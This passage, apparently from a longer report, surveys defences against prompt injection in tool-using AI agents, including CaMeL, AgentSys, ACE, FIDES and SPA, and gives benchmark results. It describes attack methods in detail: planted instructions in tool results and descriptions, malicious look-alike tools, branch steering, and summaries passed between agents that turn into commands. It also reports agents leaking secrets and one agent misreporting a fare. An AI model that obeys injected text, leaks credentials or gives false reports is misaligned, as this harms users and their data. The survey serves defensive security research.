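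This average cannot confirm the rise from one server to five, because *COPEX* compares models and kinds of attack, not numbers of servers. It also covers more than the influence of text on a model, since one attack redirected the agent's network connection at a level the model could not read, and succeeded against all nine models. For attacks through tools and servers, including their descriptions and results, the average was 62.5 per cent. A current agent with many tools can therefore still be vulnerable to purpose-built attacks, but *COPEX* does not show how much of that vulnerability comes from the number of tools.

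Maloyan and Namiot's finding that risk rises as more tools are connected is plausible, since hostile text can't cause an agent to misuse a tool that isn't connected. The size of the increase is much less certain. A company deciding whether to connect a sixth server would learn more from checking what that server can read and do than from extrapolating from their results.

### Data that moves without an attacker

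Connecting tools can also expose data even when every server is honest and no page contains a planted instruction. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents copy credentials, such as passwords and access keys, from one place to another during routine work. They gave agents eight servers, including a browser, a database, a file system and a command line, and 147 tasks such as writing a status report or preparing a deployment script. Five models produced 3,615 traces, or records of complete runs.

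The researchers tracked the data with canaries, which are invented secrets that look real but occur nowhere else. A canary might imitate the access key for a payment service. The process works as follows:

1. Before the task, the researchers put canaries into files, database tables and web pages.
2. The software records every tool call and notes when a result contains a canary.
3. It searches the arguments of later calls for the same string.
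4. If the string appears in a call that writes to another location, the software records a transfer.

String matching needs no judgement about what the model meant, but it misses secrets that the model has paraphrased or encoded. A judge model reviewed 150 runs in which string matching had found nothing and flagged 8 per cent of them for some disclosure.

Sometimes the user asks for the transfer. An agent told to copy an entire project has to copy the passwords in it, and GPT-5.4 transferred canaries in 81 per cent of such runs. The main measure therefore excludes these runs and covers only tasks that asked for something new, such as a summary or a script, where the agent could have omitted the secret. Each model had 288 runs on these tasks. The completion rates below cover all 387 of each model's runs with realistic secrets.

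| Model | Secrets carried across against policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 41.3% | 92.2% |

These figures measure the flow of data, not obedience to planted instructions. A model that followed no injected instructions could still paste a password into a report. The figures are not rates of cross-tool contamination, because the tasks came from the user and no tool returned text meant to redirect the agent. They matter here because an attacker who can read the place where the data ends up may not need to control the agent.

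The transfers also vary in seriousness. In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a status report from a web page and included the administrator's email address each time. This counted as a violation because the address was one of the canaries, but many companies would worry far less about it than about a database password. In another task, the user asked the model to keep a database "in sync" with a web page, and it copied users' access keys into the database. The user hadn't specifically asked for the keys, but it is debatable whether a synchronised database should have left them out. The researchers classified any task without an explicit instruction to copy as one where the agent could omit secrets, so they regard their rates as an upper bound in this respect.

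### Pathways and prompts

The data's route mattered more than the model. For GPT-5.4, the rate of transfers against policy was 66.7 per cent from a browser to a local file, database or knowledge store, 20.5 per cent from configuration files to scripts, 15.2 per cent from databases to exported material, and 0 per cent from one file to another. The browser figure comes from only 21 runs, but when the researchers counted all transfers, including those the task required, the rate for the browser route was high for every model, ranging from 66.7 to 92.3 per cent.

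Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that web pages are harder to filter than database results. An agent querying a database can request names without the passwords, whereas a browser returns the whole page, including any secrets on it. If this is right, connecting a browser to an agent that writes to shared storage may add more risk than connecting several servers with narrow queries. But *MCPHunt* used the same eight servers throughout, so it did not test whether transfers become more frequent as servers are added.

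Only specific instructions helped. The researchers compared a brief privacy reminder, rules for each kind of destination, and rules with examples of safe output. The percentages below come from a separate set of runs and include transfers that the task required.

| Model | No instruction | Brief reminder | Specific rules | Rules with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
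| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.2% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 30.6% | 26.9% |

In a larger set of runs with GPT-5.4, the most detailed instructions cut transfers that violated policy from 13.9 to 0.3 per cent, and the model still completed 80.5 per cent of its tasks. That is a far better result than Maloyan and Namiot got from a one-sentence instruction, but the two tests are not equivalent. In *MCPHunt*, the context contained no arguments against the rules. An attacker can add such an argument, for instance by claiming that a report must contain the access key to pass an audit.

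A guard outside the model doesn't depend on the model following a rule. In a small trial with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the browser route, the researchers' software blocked write calls that contained a tracked secret. Across 39 pairs of runs, the share of runs with an unsafe transfer fell from 79.5 to 51.3 per cent, with no clear change in task completion. About half of the runs with the software still leaked, even though it was looking for secrets the researchers had planted.

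## Reading untrusted content in a separate context

An operating system gives each running program, called a process, its own memory. If a script runs three programs in turn, the second cannot read the first one's memory. It receives only what the first passes on through an explicit channel, such as a file or a pipe (which feeds one program's output into the next).

Pirch and colleagues compare agents with operating systems. The software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel, the core program that controls access to everything else. Tools correspond to the kernel's services, and the context window to memory. The model corresponds to the user, and a kernel has to assume that an attacker may have deceived the user. In this comparison, agents lack process isolation because all their tools share one memory.

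The May 2026 study covered the most popular open-source agent in each of four categories. OpenClaw is built for broad functionality, IronClaw is a rewrite that puts security first, Nanobot has a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one context, and none had a deliberate policy for isolating tools from one another. NemoClaw's sandbox does not change this, because the whole agent, including its context, runs inside it.

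The researchers also tried 16 attacks on the agents, with up to three attempts at each. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, and 7 worked on IronClaw. One attack tested whether untrusted material could add commands to a tool call, and it worked on every agent except IronClaw. Most of the attacks on process isolation concerned stored files and sessions, such as reading another user's conversation, which worked on all four agents. The finding about shared contexts is therefore based on how the software is built, and the study gives no rate of cross-tool contamination.

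Reading a tool's output in a separate context solves only part of the problem for an agent. A processor can mark an area of memory as data and block it from running as code, but a model can't do this with text in its context. If a summary of the output is then added to the main context, the summary can include an instruction from that output. The proposed designs differ mainly in what they allow back into the main context.

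### Trust lanes

Developers sometimes use the informal term "trust lane" for a path that handles content of one trust level, with its own context and permitted tools. *Protecting AI Agents From Prompt Injection Through Tool Outputs* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes three lanes. The reading lane may fetch and search but may not write files, run commands or post anything. The planning lane receives the user's task and a short list of facts, and has no tools that change anything. The execution lane carries out an approved plan and never receives raw outside text.

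When an agent reads outside content in a separate context, it may take values from that content, but the content may not determine which actions it takes. The office assistant may copy the delivery date from the supplier's page into its notes, but text on the page may not make it query the customer database. This rule is less restrictive than blocking all data between servers, which made about a third of previously successful tasks fail in Maloyan and Namiot's test.

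The blog post's own design only approximates the rule, because the planner, the model that decides which tools to call, still reads text taken from the page. A filter removes phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and passes up to twelve facts to the planner. The sample code also marks content as untrusted only if its source begins with "https://", so an email from a stranger could count as internal. The post recommends the filter only to reduce the risk and relies on the separation for the rest of the protection.

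### Workers that return typed values

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, took process isolation as their model and gave each tool result a reader of its own. In AgentSys, a main agent plans the task and short-lived workers read what the tools return. For the supplier's page, it would work like this:

1. Before calling the web reader, the main agent declares what it wants back, such as a number for the delivery time and a text field for the payment terms.
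2. The software fetches the page and gives it to a new worker, along with the declaration and a list of the calls made so far. The worker sees neither the employee's request nor the conversation.
3. The worker fills in the fields and returns them in JSON, a standard format for structured data.
4. The software discards the worker's context, including the page, and the main agent continues with the returned fields.

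A worker may call further tools. Before any call that could change something, another model, which sees no tool results, compares the call with the user's request. If that model rejects the call, a sanitiser deletes passages that look like instructions and the worker starts again.

Discarding the page matters because any planted text otherwise stays in the context for every later decision. When an undefended agent did tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time if the planted text first appeared in the first tool result, 15.4 per cent if it first appeared in the second and 5.9 per cent if it first appeared in the third.

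Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank and travel service, with attacks planted in tool results. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.66 to 0.78 per cent. Separate contexts accounted for most of the reduction. Without the checking model and the sanitiser, the rate was 2.19 per cent, compared with 8.62 per cent when both were used in a shared context.

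The returned fields are the weak point because the main agent reads them, and a text field meant for a name can also hold an instruction. The format check is also looser than the design suggests, because the software accepts any valid JSON object and treats the declared fields as guidance. Wen and colleagues tried to exploit this by telling the worker to append an extra field, and the attack success rate rose to 1.43 per cent. An automated attacker that kept refining its text reached 2.06 per cent overall and 6.94 per cent on the banking tasks.

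### Fixing the plan before reading

AgentSys lets the main agent choose its next step after each result. A stricter design, called plan-then-execute, settles the steps first. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations, includes this design. Willison (2025) summarises the paper under the same title.

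In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before it sees any calendar entry, the agent plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. A malicious entry may then corrupt the body of the email, but it can't change the recipient.

With the same design, the office assistant would plan to read the page, write the notes and email them to the colleague. The supplier's line could not add a database query to that plan, so the customer list would stay in the database. The line could still change the notes, for example by inserting a statement that the company has accepted the new terms.

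A variant called map-reduce further limits what a sub-agent can send back. For example, an agent looking for this month's invoices gives each file to a separate sub-agent, which answers only yes or no. A malicious file can still cause its sub-agent to wrongly include it or leave it out, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction back to the main agent.

### The dual-model pattern

Some tasks need text from an outside source, such as a summary, to pass from one tool to another. The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, lets the planner handle such text without reading it. The planner has access to the tools but sees only trusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The software stores each piece of outside text under a name and shows the planner only the name. The office assistant's task would run as follows:

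1. The planner reads the employee's request and calls the web reader.
2. The software stores the page as PAGE and tells the planner that PAGE is ready.
3. The planner asks for a summary of PAGE. The quarantined model reads the page and writes one, which the software stores as NOTES.
4. The planner calls the email tool with the colleague's address and the name NOTES.
5. The software replaces the name with the stored text and sends the email.

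The supplier's request for a list of customers reaches only the quarantined model, which can't query the database. At worst, that model copies the request into the notes, where the colleague may find it odd. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* also finds, in its formal model of the pattern, that an injection can't add a tool call.

However, an attacker may not need to add a tool call. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain. Separating the planner from the data is generally enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47, the plan already contained something the attacker could use. For the office assistant, this would happen if the employee asked it to send the notes to "the contact named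 on the page". The supplier, or anyone else able to edit the page, could then choose the recipient without adding a step.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to deal with such cases as well. They described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. CaMeL keeps the two models but has the planner write its whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of the programming language Python. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains how the parts fit together. For the employee's original request, the program might look like this:

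```
page  = read_web(supplier_page)
notes = ask_quarantined("Summarise the delivery terms", page)
send_email(to=colleague, body=notes)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with where the value came from and who may see it. Because the notes derive from the page, they inherit the page's tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which is a rule written in code. A policy for the email tool might require that the recipient's address come from the employee, or that the recipient be allowed to see everything in the message.

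In the original attack, CaMeL gives the same result as the dual-model pattern, because the program contains no database query and names only one recipient. The results can differ when the employee asks for the notes to go to the contact named on the page, because the program then has an extra line in which the quarantined model finds the address. The dual-model pattern would send the email to whatever address that model returned, while in CaMeL the tag shows that the address came from the page, so a policy can stop the email. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes similar labels that the company offers for its own agent software.

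The program may also branch, for example by sending the notes to a manager if the delivery time exceeds ten days. The page can then influence which of the planner's branches runs, but it can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a breach of the plan.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks values. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the second step never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as depending on the balance, even though "rich" reveals that the balance isn't low. This should be hard to exploit through a supplier's page, because the planner writes the program without reading the page. But the planner could write such a program by accident. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks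 these dependencies, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*.

### Security and cost in tests

Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.66% | 63.54% | 0.82 million |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% | 3.25 million |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.97% | 6.09 million |

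AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and CaMeL used more than seven times as many. AgentSys completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which Wen and colleagues attribute to a shorter context with less irrelevant material. CaMeL completed fewer than half as many, but the test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and CaMeL's planner has to write a working program for data it hasn't seen.

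Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with newer models on 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. Some runs under attack did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
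| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Very few attacks succeeded with the policies off. Turning the policies on stopped those too, but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. On this benchmark, the added security doesn't seem to justify the lost tasks, although the policies would matter more against an attacker who knew the likely plan and targeted the values in it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies, so their results show how much fixing the plan in advance reduces performance. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate of five models by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. They conclude that more capable models cope better with the restrictions, although the trend was not perfectly regular.

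The strongest models also had the least to gain from CaMeL. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, planted attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Fable 5 only 1.5 per cent of the time and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show the models are immune, because the attacks did not adapt to them. The argument for using CaMeL with such models is that its main restriction holds however an attacker words the text.

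*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows how much the choice of attacks affects the results. On a selection of older test cases, no attack succeeded, with or without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5 per cent succeeded with CaMeL, which completed 27.5 per cent of the tasks. Another defence in the same test let through 7.5 per cent of the attacks but completed 90 per cent of the tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks.

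### Isolated tools with malicious descriptions

CaMeL's planner reads tool descriptions but not web pages, and Peters-Gill and colleagues count those descriptions as trusted information. AgentSys also puts tool descriptions in the main agent's context, and its threat model covers only attacks through tool results. In both systems, the web reader's vendor could therefore still influence the planner through the tool's description.

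Two other systems focus on tools from different suppliers. *IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a hub-and-spoke design. Each tool runs in its own spoke, a separate process with its own model and memory, and all messages between spokes go through the hub. A planning model in the hub reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and lists the tools that may be useful. A second model, the manager, then calls them one at a time and reads what they return.

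*ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, describes three attacks on IsolateGPT. In each, the user asked to compare taxi fares from two tools, MetroHail and QuickRide, and QuickRide was malicious. In the first attack, QuickRide returned a warning that criminals were using all fare calculators to distribute drugs. The manager stopped work without calling MetroHail and reported a technical error to the user. In the second, QuickRide's output included an instruction to report an inflated fare for MetroHail, which the manager followed. In the third, QuickRide's description instructed the planning model to leave MetroHail out, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare. The tools ran in separate processes throughout, but the hub's models still processed their descriptions and results together.

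ACE, the researchers' own system, keeps descriptions away from the plan. It works in three stages:

1. A planner that sees only the user's request, and not the list of installed tools, writes a program using imaginary tools, such as one that looks up a MetroHail fare.
2. Another model compares each imaginary tool with each suitable installed tool separately, so one tool's description can't argue against another. The software then checks that the finished plan respects the user's rules on where information may go.
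3. The software runs each chosen tool in its own container and treats the results purely as data of a declared type.

All three taxi attacks failed against ACE. When QuickRide returned an instruction where the program expected a number, the user saw MetroHail's correct fare and an error for QuickRide. In 1,054 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, ACE never called the attacker's tool, and it used an appropriate tool in 60 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the models. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, each request cost 1 to 55 US cents and took 11 to 48 seconds. Requests were expensive when many tools were installed, because ACE may have to compare every imaginary tool with every real one.

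In *Les Dissonances*, Li and colleagues nevertheless got malicious tools into both systems. Against IsolateGPT, they used a tool that claimed to add tax and tips to MetroHail's fare. The planning model, GPT-4o, placed it directly after MetroHail in all ten trials. IsolateGPT prompts the user for approval before one tool receives another's data, but a user who wants a taxi fare has little reason to refuse a tool that appears to calculate it.

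An attack on ACE used a rival tool called MetroHailFareLookup. Its description matched ACE's imaginary tool more closely than the real MetroHail's did, and ACE always chose it. The rival accepted and returned the right types of data, so it passed the later checks. Running a tool in isolation does not help if its description has already got it selected for the task, because the plan itself then sends it the user's data and uses its answer.

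The helper caused cross-tool contamination because it changed how IsolateGPT used MetroHail, whereas the rival only replaced MetroHail. ACE prevented one tool's description from changing the rest of the plan, but it could not determine which of two plausible suppliers was trustworthy.

Li, Mallick and colleagues had seen similar cases in their own tests. In 3 of 2,000 trials on another benchmark, ACE called an attacker's tool because it suited the task. They did not count these calls as security violations, which is reasonable if ACE only has to protect the plan. A user whose travel data goes to an impostor would probably call that a violation, and would need some check on who supplies the tools.

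Isolation also limited what IsolateGPT could do in Wen and colleagues' test, where it completed only 6.25 per cent of the tasks. No attack succeeded against it, but because it completed so few tasks, this result is weak evidence of how well it would protect a working agent.

### Summaries that become instructions

A design that keeps outside text away from one agent's planner can still pass that text to another agent's planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One queried a database, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator gave both their instructions. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

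The orchestrator's planner never saw the planted line. Its program stored the database result, had the quarantined model summarise it, and inserted the summary into a message telling the notification agent what to send to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the line and added a call that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Both agents had followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed between them.

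In the AgentDojo tests with several agents, this happened rarely. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1, 0.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and never with the other three models. But the researchers prove that the weakness is general. If users can ask for any sequence of two calls, and at least one tool in such a hierarchy returns untrusted data, some user request will carry that data into an agent's instructions.

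The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of stored values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner can refer to the values only by name. No attack succeeded in the 949 cases run on each model. On the maintenance benchmark, multi-CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

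AgentSys has no equivalent separation, because its main agent is meant to read the returned values. Shorter fields reduce the risk but may not remove it. The design-patterns paper suggests showing a coding agent untrusted documentation only as a list of function names, each up to 30 characters long. Willison replied that an attacker might choose the name "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which fits within the limit and spells out a command for deleting files.

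### False values in the right format

Type checks restrict only the form of an answer, so they don't catch a wrong answer in the right form. ACE rejected QuickRide's output because it was a sentence instead of a number. If QuickRide had returned a false number for its own fare, ACE would have displayed it. Isolation still limits the damage, because QuickRide could no longer change the fare reported for MetroHail.

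The harm is greater when a value decides what happens next. An employee might ask the assistant to cancel an order if the supplier's page gives a delivery date after Friday. Anyone who can edit the page can then get the order cancelled by changing the date. That condition is part of the planner's own plan, so none of these designs would treat the cancellation as an attack.

CaMeL's tags can help when a value comes from the wrong source. In Zhang and colleagues' refund case, a policy could require the amount to come from the order record, not the buyer's evidence. But someone has to write that policy beforehand, and a company would need many such rules to cover its ordinary work.

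Mistakes can have the same effect without an attacker. In several of Peters-Gill and colleagues' maintenance tasks, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The parent agent had written its program before the answer arrived, so the program used the data as if it were correct. An ordinary agent could have read the answer and noticed the problem.

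### When the document decides the next step

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL did so because the need for another call became apparent only after a tool had returned something, and the program, already written, had no step for it. A planner also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added this information to every tool description before testing. They regard that as a modest, one-time job.

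In the hardest tasks, the user wants the agent to take whatever action a document specifies. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL without policies, the planner sometimes solved this by writing a program with a branch for each tool and using the file's contents to determine which branch ran. The plan was still fixed in advance, but the file could trigger any action, and an attacker took control this way in two runs.

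The CaMeL paper excludes payments directed by a document from the attacks CaMeL is meant to prevent. Garby and colleagues argue that this is a limit of any defence based on where data comes from. If a user tells an agent to pay the bill described in a file, and an attacker has replaced that file, the agent can detect the fraud only by judging the contents. Under the definition used earlier, the replaced file is closer to a false value from the proper source than to contamination, because the user gave the file authority over the payment.

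Their own agent, Randori, handles such tasks by letting the planner approve specific uses of untrusted data in advance. For example, before reading a bill, the planner may approve using the amount on it in a payment. Randori also tests each program in an artificial environment before running it on real accounts. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 task runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing the contents of a bill. When the researchers removed the advance approvals, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

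Advance approval helps only if the planner can foresee which values it will need. It would not help an assistant that has to work through a supplier's list of requests without knowing beforehand what they are. AgentSys can attempt such a task because its main agent plans again after each result, but this exposes the main agent to some of the supplier's words. The design-patterns paper instead proposes limiting agents to a narrower range of tasks in return for stronger protection.

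## Labelling data by source and checking tool calls

A planner that never reads a tool's results can't adapt its plan to them. Information-flow control instead lets the agent read outside text but restricts what it can do afterwards. The technique dates from the 1970s. The software labels each piece of data by its source, combines the labels when data mixes, and checks them before a consequential tool call, such as a payment or an email. CaMeL's tags are labels of this kind. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) examined eleven real attacks on agents and found uncontrolled information flow in all of them.

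### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label records whether untrusted sources may have influenced a piece of data. A confidentiality label records who may see it. Write the two together as (i, R), where i is either trusted or untrusted and R is the set of people who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both:

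(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here i is trusted only if i₁ and i₂ are both trusted, and R₁ ∩ R₂ contains only the people who may read both sources.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with some unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not authorised to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the readers of anything it writes are

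{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so it can't send a reply to Marco without approval. The software doesn't need to recognise sales figures in the reply. This is an advantage over the string matching in *MCPHunt*, which missed secrets that a model had paraphrased.

Before a call, the software can apply two rules:

- **Integrity:** a consequential call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
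- **Confidentiality:** a call may send data to a set of recipients Q only if Q ⊆ R, meaning that every recipient may read the data.

An agent needs both the confidentiality rule and the integrity rule. Suppose a line on the supplier's page makes the office assistant address its notes to a competitor instead of the colleague. The confidentiality rule allows the email because the page is public, but the integrity rule blocks it because untrusted text may have influenced the recipient. Now suppose the company has wrongly labelled the page as trusted, and the page contains a planted request to send the supplier the customer list. The integrity rule won't stop this email, but the confidentiality rule will, because the supplier isn't among the list's permitted readers.

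### Why one untrusted result is enough

In an ordinary program, software can often trace which inputs a result depends on. It can't do this reliably for a language model, because attention gives every earlier token some weight. The cautious solution is to give each output the join of the labels of all the messages in the context:

ℓ(output) = ℓ(m₁) ⊔ ℓ(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₜ)

A single untrusted message therefore makes the whole output untrusted. The output then joins the context for the next step, and no later message can restore the trusted label. Suppose the assistant reads the supplier's page and the employee then asks it to book a meeting room. The supplier almost certainly didn't influence the booking, but the software has to treat it as something the supplier may have influenced, because the label records any possible influence.

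Tool descriptions are also part of the context, so the join should include their labels. If the company labelled the outside vendor's description of the web reader as untrusted, every output would be untrusted from the first step, and the integrity rule would block every consequential call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* by assuming that all tool descriptions are trusted. Their system can therefore prevent contamination through tool results but not through tool descriptions.

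### How FIDES hides and reveals data

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a planner called FIDES that delays the spread of the untrusted label. It uses a quarantined model, as the dual-model pattern does, but hides only the data that would make the context's label more restrictive. The office assistant's task would run much as it does under that pattern, with labels added:

1. The context starts out trusted and public. The planner calls the web reader.
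2. The software labels each field of the result and compares it with the context. The page's text is untrusted, so the software stores it as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A trusted field, such as the time of retrieval, stays visible.
3. The planner has the quarantined model write a summary, which becomes a second untrusted variable, and passes its name to the email tool.
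4. The software fills in the stored text and checks the call against the email tool's policy.

The planner chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, and only the body of the email is untrusted. As in CaMeL, a policy can allow such an email but block one with an untrusted recipient.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. FIDES then lets the planner inspect the variable, but the context takes on the variable's label, and the integrity rule blocks consequential calls from then on. To avoid this, the planner can send the quarantined model a narrower query. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails proposes a meeting. The planner requests a yes or no, inspects only that answer, and has the quarantined model pass the meeting details to the calendar tool in another variable.

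FIDES adds the type of a value to its label. A yes or no carries one bit of information, a choice from a fixed list carries somewhat more, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy may therefore accept an untrusted yes or no in a decision where it would reject untrusted text.

### Security and utility of FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic planner and 21 times against FIDES. No attacks succeeded against either planner when policy checks were added. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers inspected these and didn't count them as real injections.

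The result of zero depends on nearly ideal labels. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company would have to label its fields without knowing where the attacks will be. Many of the test's policies also checked only whether the planner had chosen the call in a trusted context and ignored the labels of the arguments. An attacker who changed a payment's amount without changing the plan could get past such a policy.

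With the checks on, both planners stopped the attacks, but FIDES could complete more tasks. The percentages below are for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, with no attacks.

| Planner | Policy checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Basic | On | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES | Off | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| FIDES | On | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

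Averaged over the four environments, the basic planner's completion rate fell from 84 to 44 per cent when the researchers turned the checks on. FIDES completed 61 per cent with the checks on, recovering less than half of that loss. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, the banking task of following a file's instructions should fail under the integrity rule. Others came from mistakes, which were more common with GPT-4o. In one Slack task, GPT-4o fetched a list of channels although the user had already named the right one, which needlessly made the context untrusted.

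To protect confidentiality, FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or summarises, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block nearly every public action after the agent had read anything private.

### Labels in released software

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. A developer has to label each data source, and the software treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If the developer forgets a label, the protection for that tool is therefore disabled without any warning.

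Developers would have less to label if servers supplied the labels. Microsoft proposes sending labels in the metadata fields that MCP already provides, and worked with GitHub to add this option to GitHub's official server. The server marks anything it reads in a public repository as untrusted and open to all readers, while content from a private repository counts as trusted but confidential. With these labels, the agent in the Pac-Man repository attack could still have read the owner's private projects, but its context would then have been labelled both untrusted and private, and a policy would have stopped it from posting anything publicly. The scheme is rough because it trusts everyone who can write to a private repository.

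### A check at the MCP gateway

FIDES requires changes to the agent's own software. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a Brown University master's thesis, describes SAMOS, which checks tool calls in a gateway between the agent application and its MCP servers. The user lists the gateway instead of the servers in the application's settings, so every MCP call passes through it.

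SAMOS labels tools rather than data. A tool's developer or an administrator marks what the tool reads, and what it writes to, as high or low confidentiality. The gateway keeps one confidentiality level for the whole session and updates it after each call. In the GitHub attack, reading the public issue sets the session's level to low, and the gateway then blocks the agent's attempt to read a private repository.

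This check comes earlier than Microsoft's, which would allow the private read and block the public post. It is also stricter, because it would block an agent that a developer asked to compare a public bug report with private code, even if the agent published nothing. SAMOS has no integrity label, so it would not stop the supplier's page from changing the recipient of the assistant's notes, because the notes contain nothing confidential.

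Labelling tools is quicker than labelling data, but tool labels fail when one tool reads both public and private material, as GitHub's file reader does. Ntousakis suggests either splitting such a tool in two or having it report the confidentiality of each file it returns. The evidence for SAMOS is a case study of the GitHub attack, which does not measure how many ordinary tasks SAMOS blocks.

### Labels that last across requests

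In most of these designs, the labels last only as long as the session. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) considers an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and is asked on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". An attacker has put a false account number on the invoice. If the agent stored the invoice without its label, nothing would mark it as untrusted when the agent plans the payment on Tuesday. Attacks that plant memories in an agent exploit the same loss of labels between sessions.

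SPA stores each result with its label. The planner receives only a description of the stored invoice, which gives its format, its purpose and the request that produced it. It uses this description to write a complete plan before any tool runs. The software then works through the plan, combines the labels at each step and rejects the whole plan if any call breaks a rule. If a step runs only when some condition holds, the software adds the condition's label to that step. A payment that is made only if an untrusted page contains certain content is therefore untrusted, even if the user supplied the amount and the account.

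Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on their own version of it, which spreads each task over several requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

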